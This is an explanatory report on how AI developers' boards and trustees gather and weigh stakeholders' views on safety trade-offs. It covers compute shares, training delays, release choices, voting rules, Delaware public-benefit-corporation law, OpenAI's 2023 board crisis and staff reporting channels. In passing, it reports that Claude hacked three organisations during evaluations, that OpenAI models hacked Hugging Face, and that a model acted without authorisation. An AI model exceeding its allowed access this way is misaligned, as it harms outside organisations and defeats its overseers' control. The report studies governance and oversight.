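# How AI developers' boards and trustees can elicit and weigh stakeholders' preferences on safety trade-offs

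## What a governing body decides and whose wishes it can consider

The governing body of an AI developer is the board of directors, board committee or trust that has formal power over the company's decisions or over who makes them. Some of its decisions involve safety trade-offs, in which more safety requires more money, computing power or time, or reduces capability. For example, it may have to decide how much to spend on safety research, or whether to release a model that some of its makers distrust. Founders, shareholders, staff, customers, outside experts, regulators and the public all have a stake in these choices, and they often disagree. To take account of them, a governing body has to find out what they want, decide how much each of them should count, and combine the answers into one decision.

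AI developers have published little about how their boards elicit and weigh stakeholders' preferences on safety trade-offs. Formal methods exist, but most were developed in legislatures, forecasting and voting theory, and there is little sign so far that AI companies' boards use them.

### Compute, delay and release

Most public figures on safety spending concern computing power (compute). The most exact comes from *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published on 17 September 2026. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development in the week of 13–20 July. For research that AI itself carried out, the share was about 12%. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* describes both figures as conservative, because Anthropic counted compute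 as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reported that the company also acknowledged that some safety research depends more on people than on chips, and that no standard method exists for such measurements.

OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told MIT Technology Review in September 2026 that the company had moved 5% to 10% of its computing resources from training new models to safety work. HeadTopics' *Anthropic and OpenAI Redirect Resources to AI Safety Amid Revenue Losses* reports his statement second-hand. A month earlier, OpenAI had said that its new safety monitoring required about 20% extra compute, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*.

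These percentages measure different things, so they don't show that OpenAI devotes more compute to safety than Anthropic. Anthropic's 6% is the share of research compute that went to safety in a single week. OpenAI's 5–10% is a change in share, which doesn't give the current share without a starting point. A company that went from 1% to 8% and one that went from 20% to 27% could both report a shift of seven points. Anthropic's figure also covers only research compute, whereas Chen spoke of computing resources in general. If research took two thirds of a company's compute, 6% of research compute would be 4% of the whole. The 20% is extra compute, measured relative to what OpenAI's monitored workloads already use. If OpenAI monitored every workload, 100 units of compute would become 120, and monitoring would make up a sixth of the new total.

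Producing comparable figures would require detailed records. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log all its workloads in a database, with the hours of chip time, the type of chip, the user, the model and the data. The company would then convert different chips to a common unit, separate capabilities research from everything else, and publish each category's share of computing use. Dean and Larsen think this basic version is too easy to game, and argue that further auditing could hold the error to about 6% even where companies have strong reasons to cheat. A board has an easier task than an outside auditor because it can order management to produce the log. Directors need that log to know what resources a vote for "10% for safety" would commit.

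A delay is easier to state than a share of compute, but harder to check. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage. Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of security and of alignment (making a model behave in accordance with human values and intent) than it had at the time, and Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. The company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with progress by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

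Amodei announced two further measures in the same essay. Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained frontier model for research on more capable successors, though alignment, security and safety researchers may use the model at once. It is also moving more than 100 employees to safety projects, in addition to dozens who had already moved, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, as Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. These measures are hard to convert into a share of compute. The significance of moving a hundred people depends on how many technical staff Anthropic has and what those people would otherwise have done. How much a week's delay matters depends on how close the rivals are; Amodei called six weeks very substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

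Outsiders also cannot verify the six-week delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day when training starts. The post traces the delay to the prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October before its stock market flotation, which said the company had put off pretraining "for more than a month" and warned that safety measures could reduce its revenue and slow it relative to competitors. The post accepts that Anthropic moved something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. OpenAI's pauses came at a different stage. In August 2026 it described a two-week halt to reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards, on models it meant to deploy. Its largest planned training run was still on hold, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the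 Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. Six weeks without pretraining may be a bigger or smaller sacrifice than two weeks without reinforcement learning.

Once a model exists, the company can release it to everyone, release it to a limited group or keep it in-house. Anthropic kept the first Claude in-house in the summer of 2022 for further safety testing. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and TIME's *Inside Anthropic* judged that Anthropic's decision had likely cost it billions of dollars. Limited release became common in 2026. Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model in April, and in October Google did the same with Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI with GPT-6.1 Astra, according to HeadTopics. Restricting access is expensive because new models bring in most of an AI company's revenue, as Anthropic's prospectus shows. On 30 November, Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release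 of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that Anthropic was pausing the general release of new advanced models. Tech Trenches describes a narrower measure, in which Anthropic is holding back some newer models until the filters against misuse improve, and notes that Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 only three weeks before.

Executives announced these decisions. A board can act earlier, by approving budgets and release policies, or later, by questioning the executives or replacing them. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which summarises reporting by Bloomberg, describes how one such policy worked under pressure. In February 2025 members of Anthropic's safety team warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, soon to be released, might help someone make biological weapons. Rivals were hurrying out their own models, and Amodei was closing a funding round that valued Anthropic at more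 than $61 billion. The company's existing Responsible Scaling Policy required it, if the fear proved right, to add safeguards, or to weaken or postpone the model if it could not add them at once. Amodei ordered more tests. After almost a week the team concluded that the model was less powerful than it had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late.

### Who has a stake and what they know

The warning about Claude 3.7 Sonnet came from people who had worked on its safety, and a board could hardly have reached it alone. One reason to consult stakeholders, apart from concern for their interests, is that they know things directors do not.

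Staff see test results and near misses first. OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September 2026 over safety concerns that its researchers had raised, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. But staff also compete for resources. Researchers at OpenAI must apply to top executives for computing credits. The Irish Times's *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) reports, citing people close to the company, that executives often refused researchers who did not work on language models, or gave them too little to test their ideas. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, disputed this account and said that long-term research still took most of the company's compute. A researcher who asks the board for more safety compute may therefore be right about the danger but also want a larger budget.

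Many employees hold shares in the company too. The Harvard Law Review chapter *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025) calls stakeholders with a large claim on future profits "superstakeholders", a group that includes scarce technical staff and the large technology companies that supply computing power. It argues that OpenAI and Anthropic weakened their shareholders to protect their missions, but left themselves open to pressure for profit from these other groups. If that is right, a board cannot assume that staff will favor safety and investors will favor profit, because a safety researcher with valuable shares has an interest in both.

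Founders and executives stand to gain or lose control, reputation and wealth. They know how ready a model is, where the compute goes and what they expect rivals to do, and the board usually learns these things from them. Shareholders bear the losses when a launch is delayed or damages the company, and they know how much risk they will accept. Suppliers know how much capacity they can deliver and on what terms. Customers want better models sooner, but they also suffer when a model fails in use, and they see failures that laboratory tests missed.

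Outside evaluators bring methods and a point of comparison. The nonprofit Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), which Anthropic had invited to review its data and interview its staff, estimated in autumn 2026 that the company was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, WPXI reported. Regulators may know of threats that they cannot publish, and they are accountable for harm that extends beyond a single company. Most members of the public have no relationship with the developer. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude had hacked three organisations during evaluation runs, according to KTVU. Those organisations had a strong interest in how Anthropic contained its tests but no say in it.

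### Asking, combining and weighting

Elicitation means finding out what stakeholders want, by asking them or by watching what they choose. Aggregation is the rule that turns several stakeholders' answers into one decision. Weighting means deciding how much each stakeholder or consideration counts. An invented case, similar to the one OpenAI faced over GPT-6.1 Astra, shows how much the decision can depend on each of these. In it, a new model is ready for sale, researchers have seen it act without authorisation, and the board must choose between full release, limited release and withholding the model.

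The board could start by observing what stakeholders do, which is harder to fake than what they say but is often ambiguous. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day Amodei announced the six-week delay, which might suggest that investors approved. However, Tech Trenches notes that the index company MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes at that day's close, so index funds had to buy it whatever they thought of the delay. Founders' past conduct is also ambiguous. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had at many points given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replies that the company sometimes makes a sacrifice to do the right thing, sometimes does not, and sometimes has no choice because of circumstances outsiders cannot easily see.

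A more basic problem with inferring shareholders' wishes from their behavior is that they may sell to a buyer whose plans they oppose. *Amoral Drift* sets out an argument by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales about a well-behaved company that receives a takeover bid from someone who would make it more profitable and more harmful. Each small shareholder knows that their own holding will not decide the outcome, feels little responsibility for it, and takes the money. The bid can therefore succeed even if most shareholders would have preferred the company to stay as it was. Since their sales would be poor evidence of what they wanted the company to do, a board has to ask them.

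Suppose it does, and each group of stakeholders scores the three options from 0 to 10.

| Stakeholder | Full release | Limited release | Withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| Customers | 10 | 9 | 2 |
| Founders | 9 | 10 | 7 |
| Safety researchers | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Outside experts | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Total | 29 | 30 | 35 |

Three reasonable rules produce three different decisions from the same stakeholder scores. If the board adds up the scores, it withholds the model. The board could instead use only each group's ranking of the options, with one vote per group. Under a run-off, the option with the fewest first places drops out and its supporters' votes pass to their next choice. Limited release, which only the founders rank first, drops out, and the founders' vote passes to full release, which beats withholding by three to two. If the board instead compares the options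 two at a time, limited release wins, beating both full release and withholding by three to two.

The totals favour withholding because scores, unlike rankings, record the strength of each preference. To the researchers and experts in the example, limited release is almost as bad as full release. The shareholders would like to sell the model now but could accept waiting. A ranking records only the order of the options, so a mild preference looks the same as a desperate one. But adding up the scores treats a shareholder's 10 and a researcher's 10 as equally strong, which the answers cannot confirm. A board can reduce this problem by using a unit that has meaning outside the questionnaire, such as the number of weeks' delay a stakeholder would accept to have a particular fault repaired. It cannot remove the problem, because a week's delay matters far more to some people than to others.

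Scores also reward exaggeration. If the shareholders see that withholding is going to win, they can give it a 0 instead of a 6. Its total falls to 29, and limited release, which they prefer to withholding, wins with 30. This is a strategic answer, a false statement of one's wishes made to change the result. Rankings have the same problem. Under the run-off, if the safety researchers see that full release will win, they can rank limited release first although they would rather withhold the model. Withholding then drops out, the experts' vote passes to limited release, and it beats full release, the outcome the researchers feared most. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that with three or more possible outcomes, any rule that picks one winner from people's rankings either lets a single voter decide or sometimes rewards a false ranking.

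To gain from a false answer, a stakeholder needs a fair idea of how the others will answer. That is difficult in an election with millions of voters, but founders, investors and senior staff who have argued over a release for weeks know each other's positions well. A small group therefore has more reason than a large electorate to worry about strategic answers.

Giving every group the same weight, as the totals in the table do, is also a choice. If shareholders' scores count three times, full release wins with 49, against 48 for limited release and 47 for withholding. If their scores don't count at all, withholding leads by 29 to 21, and shareholders can't change that by exaggerating. OpenAI has roughly this kind of obligation, because on safety and security issues its directors may consider only its mission and not shareholders' financial interests. A board can also change the weights without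 noticing when it lists the people to consult. If it split customers into business customers and private users, and both groups gave the same scores as "customers" did, full and limited release would tie at 39 and withholding would come last with 37.

### What Delaware law requires

Whether a board may weigh stakeholders' preferences depends on the kind of company it governs. Delaware corporate law governs many large American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation owe it and its shareholders a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves before they decide, and a duty of loyalty, which requires them to act in good faith for the company rather than for themselves. *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* (McDonnell and Rozenshtein, 2024) explains that the prevailing norm puts shareholders' financial returns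 first when safety and profit conflict.

The norm gives directors more freedom than it seems to. Under the business judgment rule, courts presume that directors who informed themselves and had no conflict of interest acted properly, and they do not retry the decision. An ordinary board could therefore withhold the model in the example because it expected a scandal or lawsuits to cost shareholders more than the delay. Its legal position would be weaker if it said openly that it had chosen the delay for the public's sake even though shareholders would be poorer. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), Delaware's Court of Chancery struck down a takeover defence at the classified-advertising site Craigslist. The directors had justified the defence by the site's public-service culture, not by the defence's value to shareholders. Directors of an ordinary company can therefore consider other stakeholders'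 wishes, but they need to connect those wishes to the shareholders' interest.

OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations (PBCs), a form of for-profit company that removes the need for this connection. Delaware's General Corporation Law requires a PBC's directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in the company's charter. A PBC's board could tell its shareholders that it was withholding a model at their expense.

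The people it did this for could not have forced it to. The statute gives them no claim against the directors, and only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance. The plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth of shares. At Anthropic's closing price of $106.45 on 30 November 2026, $2 million came to fewer than 19,000 shares, which many investors could afford. A customer, a worried researcher or one of the organisations that Claude hacked could not bring such a suit without owning shares, though they might have other claims, for breach of contract or injury.

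The statute also does not assign weights to the three interests. No single ratio of profit to public benefit would suit every kind of business that this form of company has to serve. The legislature left the balance to the directors and set a lenient test for it. A director satisfies the duty if the decision is informed and disinterested and some person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. Given the table above, one board could choose full release and another could choose withholding, and both would comply.

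McDonnell and Rozenshtein take this as a reason to expect little from the benefit corporation. They think its statements of purpose, directors' duties and disclosure would do little to stop a company from using the public interest as a pretext while it pursued profit. They have more confidence in arrangements that change who controls decisions and who chooses directors. Their criticism of enforcement is fair, but the form still permits a board to put safety ahead of revenue, which is useful to a board that already wants to. OpenAI and Anthropic have both added further rules to the form, OpenAI through its obligation to the mission and Anthropic through classes of shares with different voting rights.

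## Staff preferences: OpenAI's board crisis of November 2023 and the channels used since

In November 2023, before OpenAI became a public benefit corporation, a nonprofit controlled the business, and neither investors nor employees could vote on who sat on the nonprofit's board. The six directors were Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president and board chairman; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and three people from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. On 16 November 2023, Sutskever and the three outsiders voted to dismiss Altman. The four learned only after the vote how most of the staff would respond. Within a week, Altman had his job back and three of the four had left the board.

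### The dismissal and the staff letter

The board consulted very few people before it acted. Fan and Nguyen report in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (2025) that, according to Brockman, Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was the only member of the management team who knew of the dismissal in advance. Toner later testified that Murati and Sutskever had supplied the documents that led the directors to their decision, according to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported that Sutskever had been thinking about problems with Altman's leadership for about a year.

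Murati and Sutskever had worked closely with Altman and could describe his conduct, but the board could not learn from their documents how hundreds of other employees would react to his departure. Microsoft, which had invested $10 billion in OpenAI that year, learned of the decision only shortly before the public did. Toner said in a 2024 podcast interview that the directors kept their plans secret because they expected Altman to do everything he could to undermine them if he found out. The law firm WilmerHale, which the new board hired to review the events, concluded in March 2024 that the old board had acted without warning key stakeholders or giving Altman a chance to respond. The criticism is fair, but so is Toner's explanation, because a board cannot realistically poll employees on whether the chief executive should go without the chief executive finding out.

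OpenAI announced Altman's dismissal on 17 November and said he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Brockman lost the chairmanship and resigned as president the same day, and Murati became interim chief executive. By 18 November, according to press reports, the board wanted both men back because of pressure from investors and employees. No deal was reached, and on 19 November the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming service Twitch. On 20 November Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research laboratory there. The same day, by Fan and Nguyen's count, nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees signed an open letter to the board. Other accounts put the workforce at about 770 and the final number of signatures above 750.

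The signatories threatened to move to Microsoft unless the board reinstated both men and then resigned. They also asked for two new lead independent directors, naming Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter, and Will Hurd, a former congressman. They got most of this. Under the agreement OpenAI announced on 21 November, Altman returned as chief executive and Brockman as president, but neither got a board seat. Hurd did not join the board, but Taylor became chairman of a board that also included Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, and D'Angelo, the only one of the four directors who stayed.

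The letter changed the consequences of dismissing Altman, though it gave the directors no new evidence about his honesty. On 17 November they seemed to be choosing between OpenAI under Altman and OpenAI under someone else. Three days later, the alternative to his return was that most of the staff would work for him at Microsoft, outside the nonprofit's control. A director who distrusted Altman as much as before could reasonably prefer his return. The board still had formal authority over the decision, but the staff and Microsoft together could leave it with almost nothing to govern.

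### What the board knew about Altman

The evidence behind the dismissal became public in spring 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, Brockman and OpenAI went to trial in Oakland, California. Musk, a co-founder who had given OpenAI $38 million, accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning its charitable mission to enrich themselves.

McCauley testified by video that she had believed OpenAI's structure could resist pressure from investors, but only if executives kept the board informed. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said, according to the local news site Piedmont Exedra. She cited resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from OpenAI's own senior leaders. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* recounts that after Toner published a paper that implied some criticism of OpenAI's approach to safety, Altman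 misled another director about whether McCauley wanted Toner removed. If this is true, the board could not rely on its chief executive even to relay its own members' wishes. Directors can easily guard against this by meeting without the chief executive.

The most specific dispute was about GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI launched in November 2023. OpenAI's deployment safety board evaluated risky releases. In a recorded deposition, Murati said that Altman had not been truthful about whether a new model needed its review, according to Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*. McCauley testified that Altman had wrongly claimed that the legal department supported skipping the review of GPT-4 Turbo. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, more broadly accused Altman of releasing the model without any safety review and falsely telling others that it needed none.

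Molo's version would lead a board to ask whether the model was dangerous. Murati's and McCauley's version would trouble a board even if the model was harmless, because directors cannot test models themselves and have to trust reports that the tests took place. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid as an expert witness, was asked to assume that Molo's facts were true. He said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Even a completed review would not have guaranteed safety. Toner compared making AI models to alchemy and described the safety board's methods as becoming "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to Lopatto's live blog.

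Altman testified on 12 May that he "was not trying to deceive the Board" and felt bad about the misunderstandings, KTVU's *Live updates* reported. He acknowledged a breakdown of trust and "a big difference of opinion", but disagreed with Molo's account of Sutskever's accusation that Altman had shown a pattern of lying. He also called himself honest and trustworthy, Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reported. WilmerHale's review partly supports him. It found that the dismissal came from a loss of trust, not concern about product safety, and that his conduct had not required his removal. Zico Kolter, who joined the board in 2024, testified that in his experience OpenAI had not put profit ahead of safety.

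On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims. Musk said he would appeal. Because the case was decided on the deadline, the verdict did not settle whether Altman had misled the directors in 2023.

### What the signatures measured

More than 95% of the staff signed the letter, but the trial showed that people could sign it, or support Altman's return, for reasons other than confidence in him. Murati, whose name came first on the letter, had supplied evidence against Altman. During the crisis she was in touch with him about a possible return. Fortune (2026) quotes texts in which he asked whether things were going "directionally good or bad" and she replied "Sam this is very bad". She testified that she backed his return because she thought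 the company was at catastrophic risk of falling apart. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, similarly said she had understood his return to be the best way to stop the company from disintegrating. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, also signed the letter.

Suppose 300 of 700 employees trusted Altman, 300 had no view and 100 distrusted him, but all 700 expected the company to collapse without him. All of them might sign, and the directors would receive the same letter as if everyone had trusted him. The letter also combined several demands, so an employee who wanted Altman back but wanted to keep Toner and McCauley on the board could not express both preferences by signing.

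Signing was public, and Altman, who stood to return as chief executive, could read the names. McCauley testified that she and other directors had heard reports of Altman and Brockman calling employees to tell them about an "evil coup". The pressure to sign probably grew with the number of signatures. Employees who had not signed were still in the majority after 100 signatures, but after 600 they were conspicuous and had good reason to expect Altman back. The last hundred signatures are therefore weaker evidence of private opinion than the first hundred.

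Employees also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was arranging to buy shares from them in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put the sale in doubt. Sutskever alone held about $4 billion in vested shares, according to evidence from the lawsuit. Carrying out the threat to leave would have destroyed much of this wealth, so staff with shares had a reason to make the threat and hope the board gave in.

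Microsoft's offer made the threat to leave believable. The signatories wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had positions for everyone at OpenAI. Without that assurance, each employee would have had to consider the prospect of a job search before signing, and the directors might have doubted that many would leave. But willingness to accept a job at Microsoft is poor evidence of a preference for working there, and the directors never saw how many employees would have moved.

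The letter was nonetheless good evidence that a large part of the staff might leave, which the board most needed to know and had not found out. Fan and Nguyen read the letter as rejecting the argument that OpenAI was moving too fast to consider safety, but it was weak evidence about safety trade-offs because nobody asked the signatories how much delay or spending they would support. Their demands still had consequences for safety. Campbell testified that she worried about the new directors because they lacked the safety experience of those they replaced. OpenAI later dissolved its Superalignment team, which worked on keeping AI under human control, and Campbell's own team, which studied the risks of more advanced systems. She found no suitable work elsewhere in the company and left.

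A later petition attracted even more signatures with milder wording. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Days later, more than 1,100 employees of nearly a dozen companies had petitioned the US government, as Metz and Ghaffary reported in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*. The total eventually reached nearly 1,400, according to Euro.cz's *AI si zahrává s našimi životy, bez regulace může vyhubit lidstvo*. The signatories wanted support for an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development, but did not call for an immediate slowdown. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi praises this wording because people who disagreed about the size of the danger, or about whether to slow down yet, could all sign. The drawback is that a board cannot tell from a signature which of those views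 an employee holds.

Executives supported this petition too. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, and both companies welcomed it, as Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. Staff who opposed their employers were far fewer and more guarded. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which criticised the confidentiality agreements that kept staff from speaking out. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI were anonymous. Three letters on different subjects are weak evidence, but they are consistent with the suspicion that staff sign more readily when their managers agree with them.

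### Surveys, reports and recorded dissent

"A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", a 2024 open letter signed by thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, asked the companies for an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation. A routine channel would also have helped OpenAI's directors in 2023. Suddenly polling staff about the chief executive would have revealed that the board was considering dismissing him, which a question asked every quarter would not have done.

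Four channels are in common use or under discussion, and each collects different information. An anonymous survey collects opinions from everyone, including people with no complaint. A report of non-compliance alleges that the company has broken the law or one of its own rules. A protected disclosure takes such an allegation, or a warning of danger, to someone who can act on it, and the law or the company's policy protects the person who makes it. Recorded dissent keeps an employee's or director's disagreement on file with the decision, even when the company has broken no rule.

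Two texts set most of the current expectations. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is binding and took effect in January 2026.

| Channel | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
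|---|---|---|
| Anonymous survey | Example of good practice: surveys find that staff feel able to raise concerns and know how to | No requirement |
| Report of non-compliance | Example of good practice: staff use internal channels and the company acts on reports | Large developers must offer an anonymous process, with monthly updates to the person who reported |
| Protected disclosure | Example of good practice: yearly reminders of the whistleblower policy and no retaliation for informing authorities | No retaliation against covered employees who report certain dangers or breaches |
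| Recorded dissent | Example of good practice: staff can challenge decisions about risk; no record required | No requirement |

The Code does not require signatories to survey their staff. It commits them to promoting a "healthy risk culture", and the entries in the table come from a list of possible indicators that ends in "and/or". The survey it describes would also measure whether employees dare to speak up, not what they want the company to do.

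SB 53 is stricter but narrower, covering only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. To be protected, they must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the Act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It protects reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with power to investigate. Other California law protects employees more generally when they report legal violations.

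The most useful part of SB 53 for boards applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. At least once a quarter, they must share the anonymous reports and their responses with all officers and directors except those a report accuses. Under such a rule, a qualifying complaint in 2023 that Altman had misrepresented a safety review would have gone to the other directors without passing through him. The complaint might have qualified if OpenAI had promised the review in a published safety framework, because SB 53 penalises large developers that fail to follow their own frameworks.

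Companies can go further on their own. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy let staff report possible breaches anonymously to the officer in charge of the policy, and provided a route to the board if the complaint was about that officer. Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns. Earlier that year, OpenAI had dropped agreements under which departing employees could lose their vested shares if they refused to stay silent.

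Neither the Code nor SB 53 requires a record of dissent, although the practice is old. Delaware law allows a director who votes against an unlawful dividend to escape liability by having the dissent entered in the minutes. Since 1971, the US State Department has run a Dissent Channel through which diplomats can send senior officials their disagreements with policy and expect a reply. An AI developer could do something similar by attaching the safety team's objections to the paper the board uses to decide on a release. Directors would then see the disagreement before deciding, and could later check who had been right. Such a record can't be anonymous in a small team, though, so people who fear for their careers may prefer the survey.

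### Anthropic's staff survey of August 2026

Anthropic surveyed 1,334 of its employees about the future of AI between 9 and 12 August 2026. The polling firm Morning Consult put comparable questions to 10,980 US adults between 11 and 23 August and weighted the answers to represent the country, as NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* reported. Anthropic published the comparison in October as *The AI Expectations Gap*.

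The two groups largely agreed on what AI could do at the time, but staff expected much more progress by 2030. Among staff, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by then, compared with 39% of US adults. On average, staff thought AI would be able to do 75% of their own work by 2030, while American workers said 28% of theirs. The median employee expected AI to be able to do 95% of the work of developing a new AI model by the end of 2030, and most staff expected US unemployment above 12% that year, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查*.

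A board could use these forecasts, because if AI may soon do most of the work of building models, decisions about how to supervise that work are urgent. But the reported questions cover what staff expect, not what they prefer. Two researchers who both expect a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 may disagree about whether to delay the next model. To learn staff's preferences, Anthropic would have to ask them about actual trade-offs.

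The staff figures also describe only the people who chose to answer, and those with the strongest expectations may have been keener to do so. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un'IA da Nobel entro il 2030* points to a conflict of interest, since the value of companies like Anthropic depends heavily on what people expect AI to do. Staff use unreleased models and have larger budgets for AI tools than most workers, which may make them better forecasters or just more impressed. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, said the company published the results because it is about a year and a half ahead of the wider economy in using AI. His stated purpose was to help outsiders prepare, not to guide Anthropic's own safety decisions.

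### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, less than four weeks after the survey closed, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in a series of posts on X. Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked on pretraining at OpenAI and then Anthropic, wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026).

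Coxon had no breach of the rules to report. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but that a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. He also said he believed Amodei was acting on his principles. He objected to the race itself, and Infobae's *Podría pasar el año que viene* (2026) reported that he thought anyone who tried to change things from inside would end up perpetuating the race. A non-compliance channel does not cover such a complaint. SB 53 would probably not have covered it either, because the Act protects reports to authorities and responsible colleagues, not posts on social media, and a pretraining researcher may not count as a covered employee.

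Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested. This makes his statement more credible than a signature that involved no financial loss or protected the signatory's wealth. He kept shares in OpenAI, but his criticism of both companies was unlikely to raise their value. Giving up the Anthropic shares is evidence that he was sincere, but not that he was right or that many colleagues agreed with him.

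Some Anthropic employees agreed with Coxon. One wrote in a staff group chat, "It's what we've all been saying," and another approved of Coxon for taking "the group chat public", according to The Irish Times' *Gambling with our lives* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%, and wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Hubinger stayed in his job. These employees chose to speak, so their messages cannot show how common the view was. Anthropic's board could have learned that before Coxon left from a confidential survey that asked about the pace of development.

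The companies' leaders responded within days. Altman told a staff meeting that week that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside rival laboratories. On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace and promised to bring outside evaluators into Anthropic. WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reported that Altman said OpenAI would do the same and would delay its stock market flotation until 2027. Coxon's posts may have hastened these announcements, but they were not the only cause. Amodei had already signed the July petition, and the Hugging Face attack had alarmed staff at several companies. Warnings inside a company could work too, as with the halt to GPT-6.1 Astra later that month.

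The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the members of an organisation who care most about its quality are often the first to leave when it declines, which removes the people most likely to press for improvement. When Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, a group that helps workers hold companies to their safety commitments, she encouraged those who remained to ask how to use the leverage that staying gave them. Departures can also mislead a board, because if the most worried researchers follow Coxon in leaving, a later survey could show less concern about safety even though nobody had changed their mind.

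## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee: a veto that excludes shareholders' interests

In November 2023, OpenAI's directors were bound by a charitable mission, but they gave in to pressure from staff and investors. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it kept the mission's priority over profit only for decisions about safety and security. In those decisions, its directors must not consider shareholders' financial interests, and a committee of the nonprofit can stop the company from releasing a model.

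### What the attorneys general required

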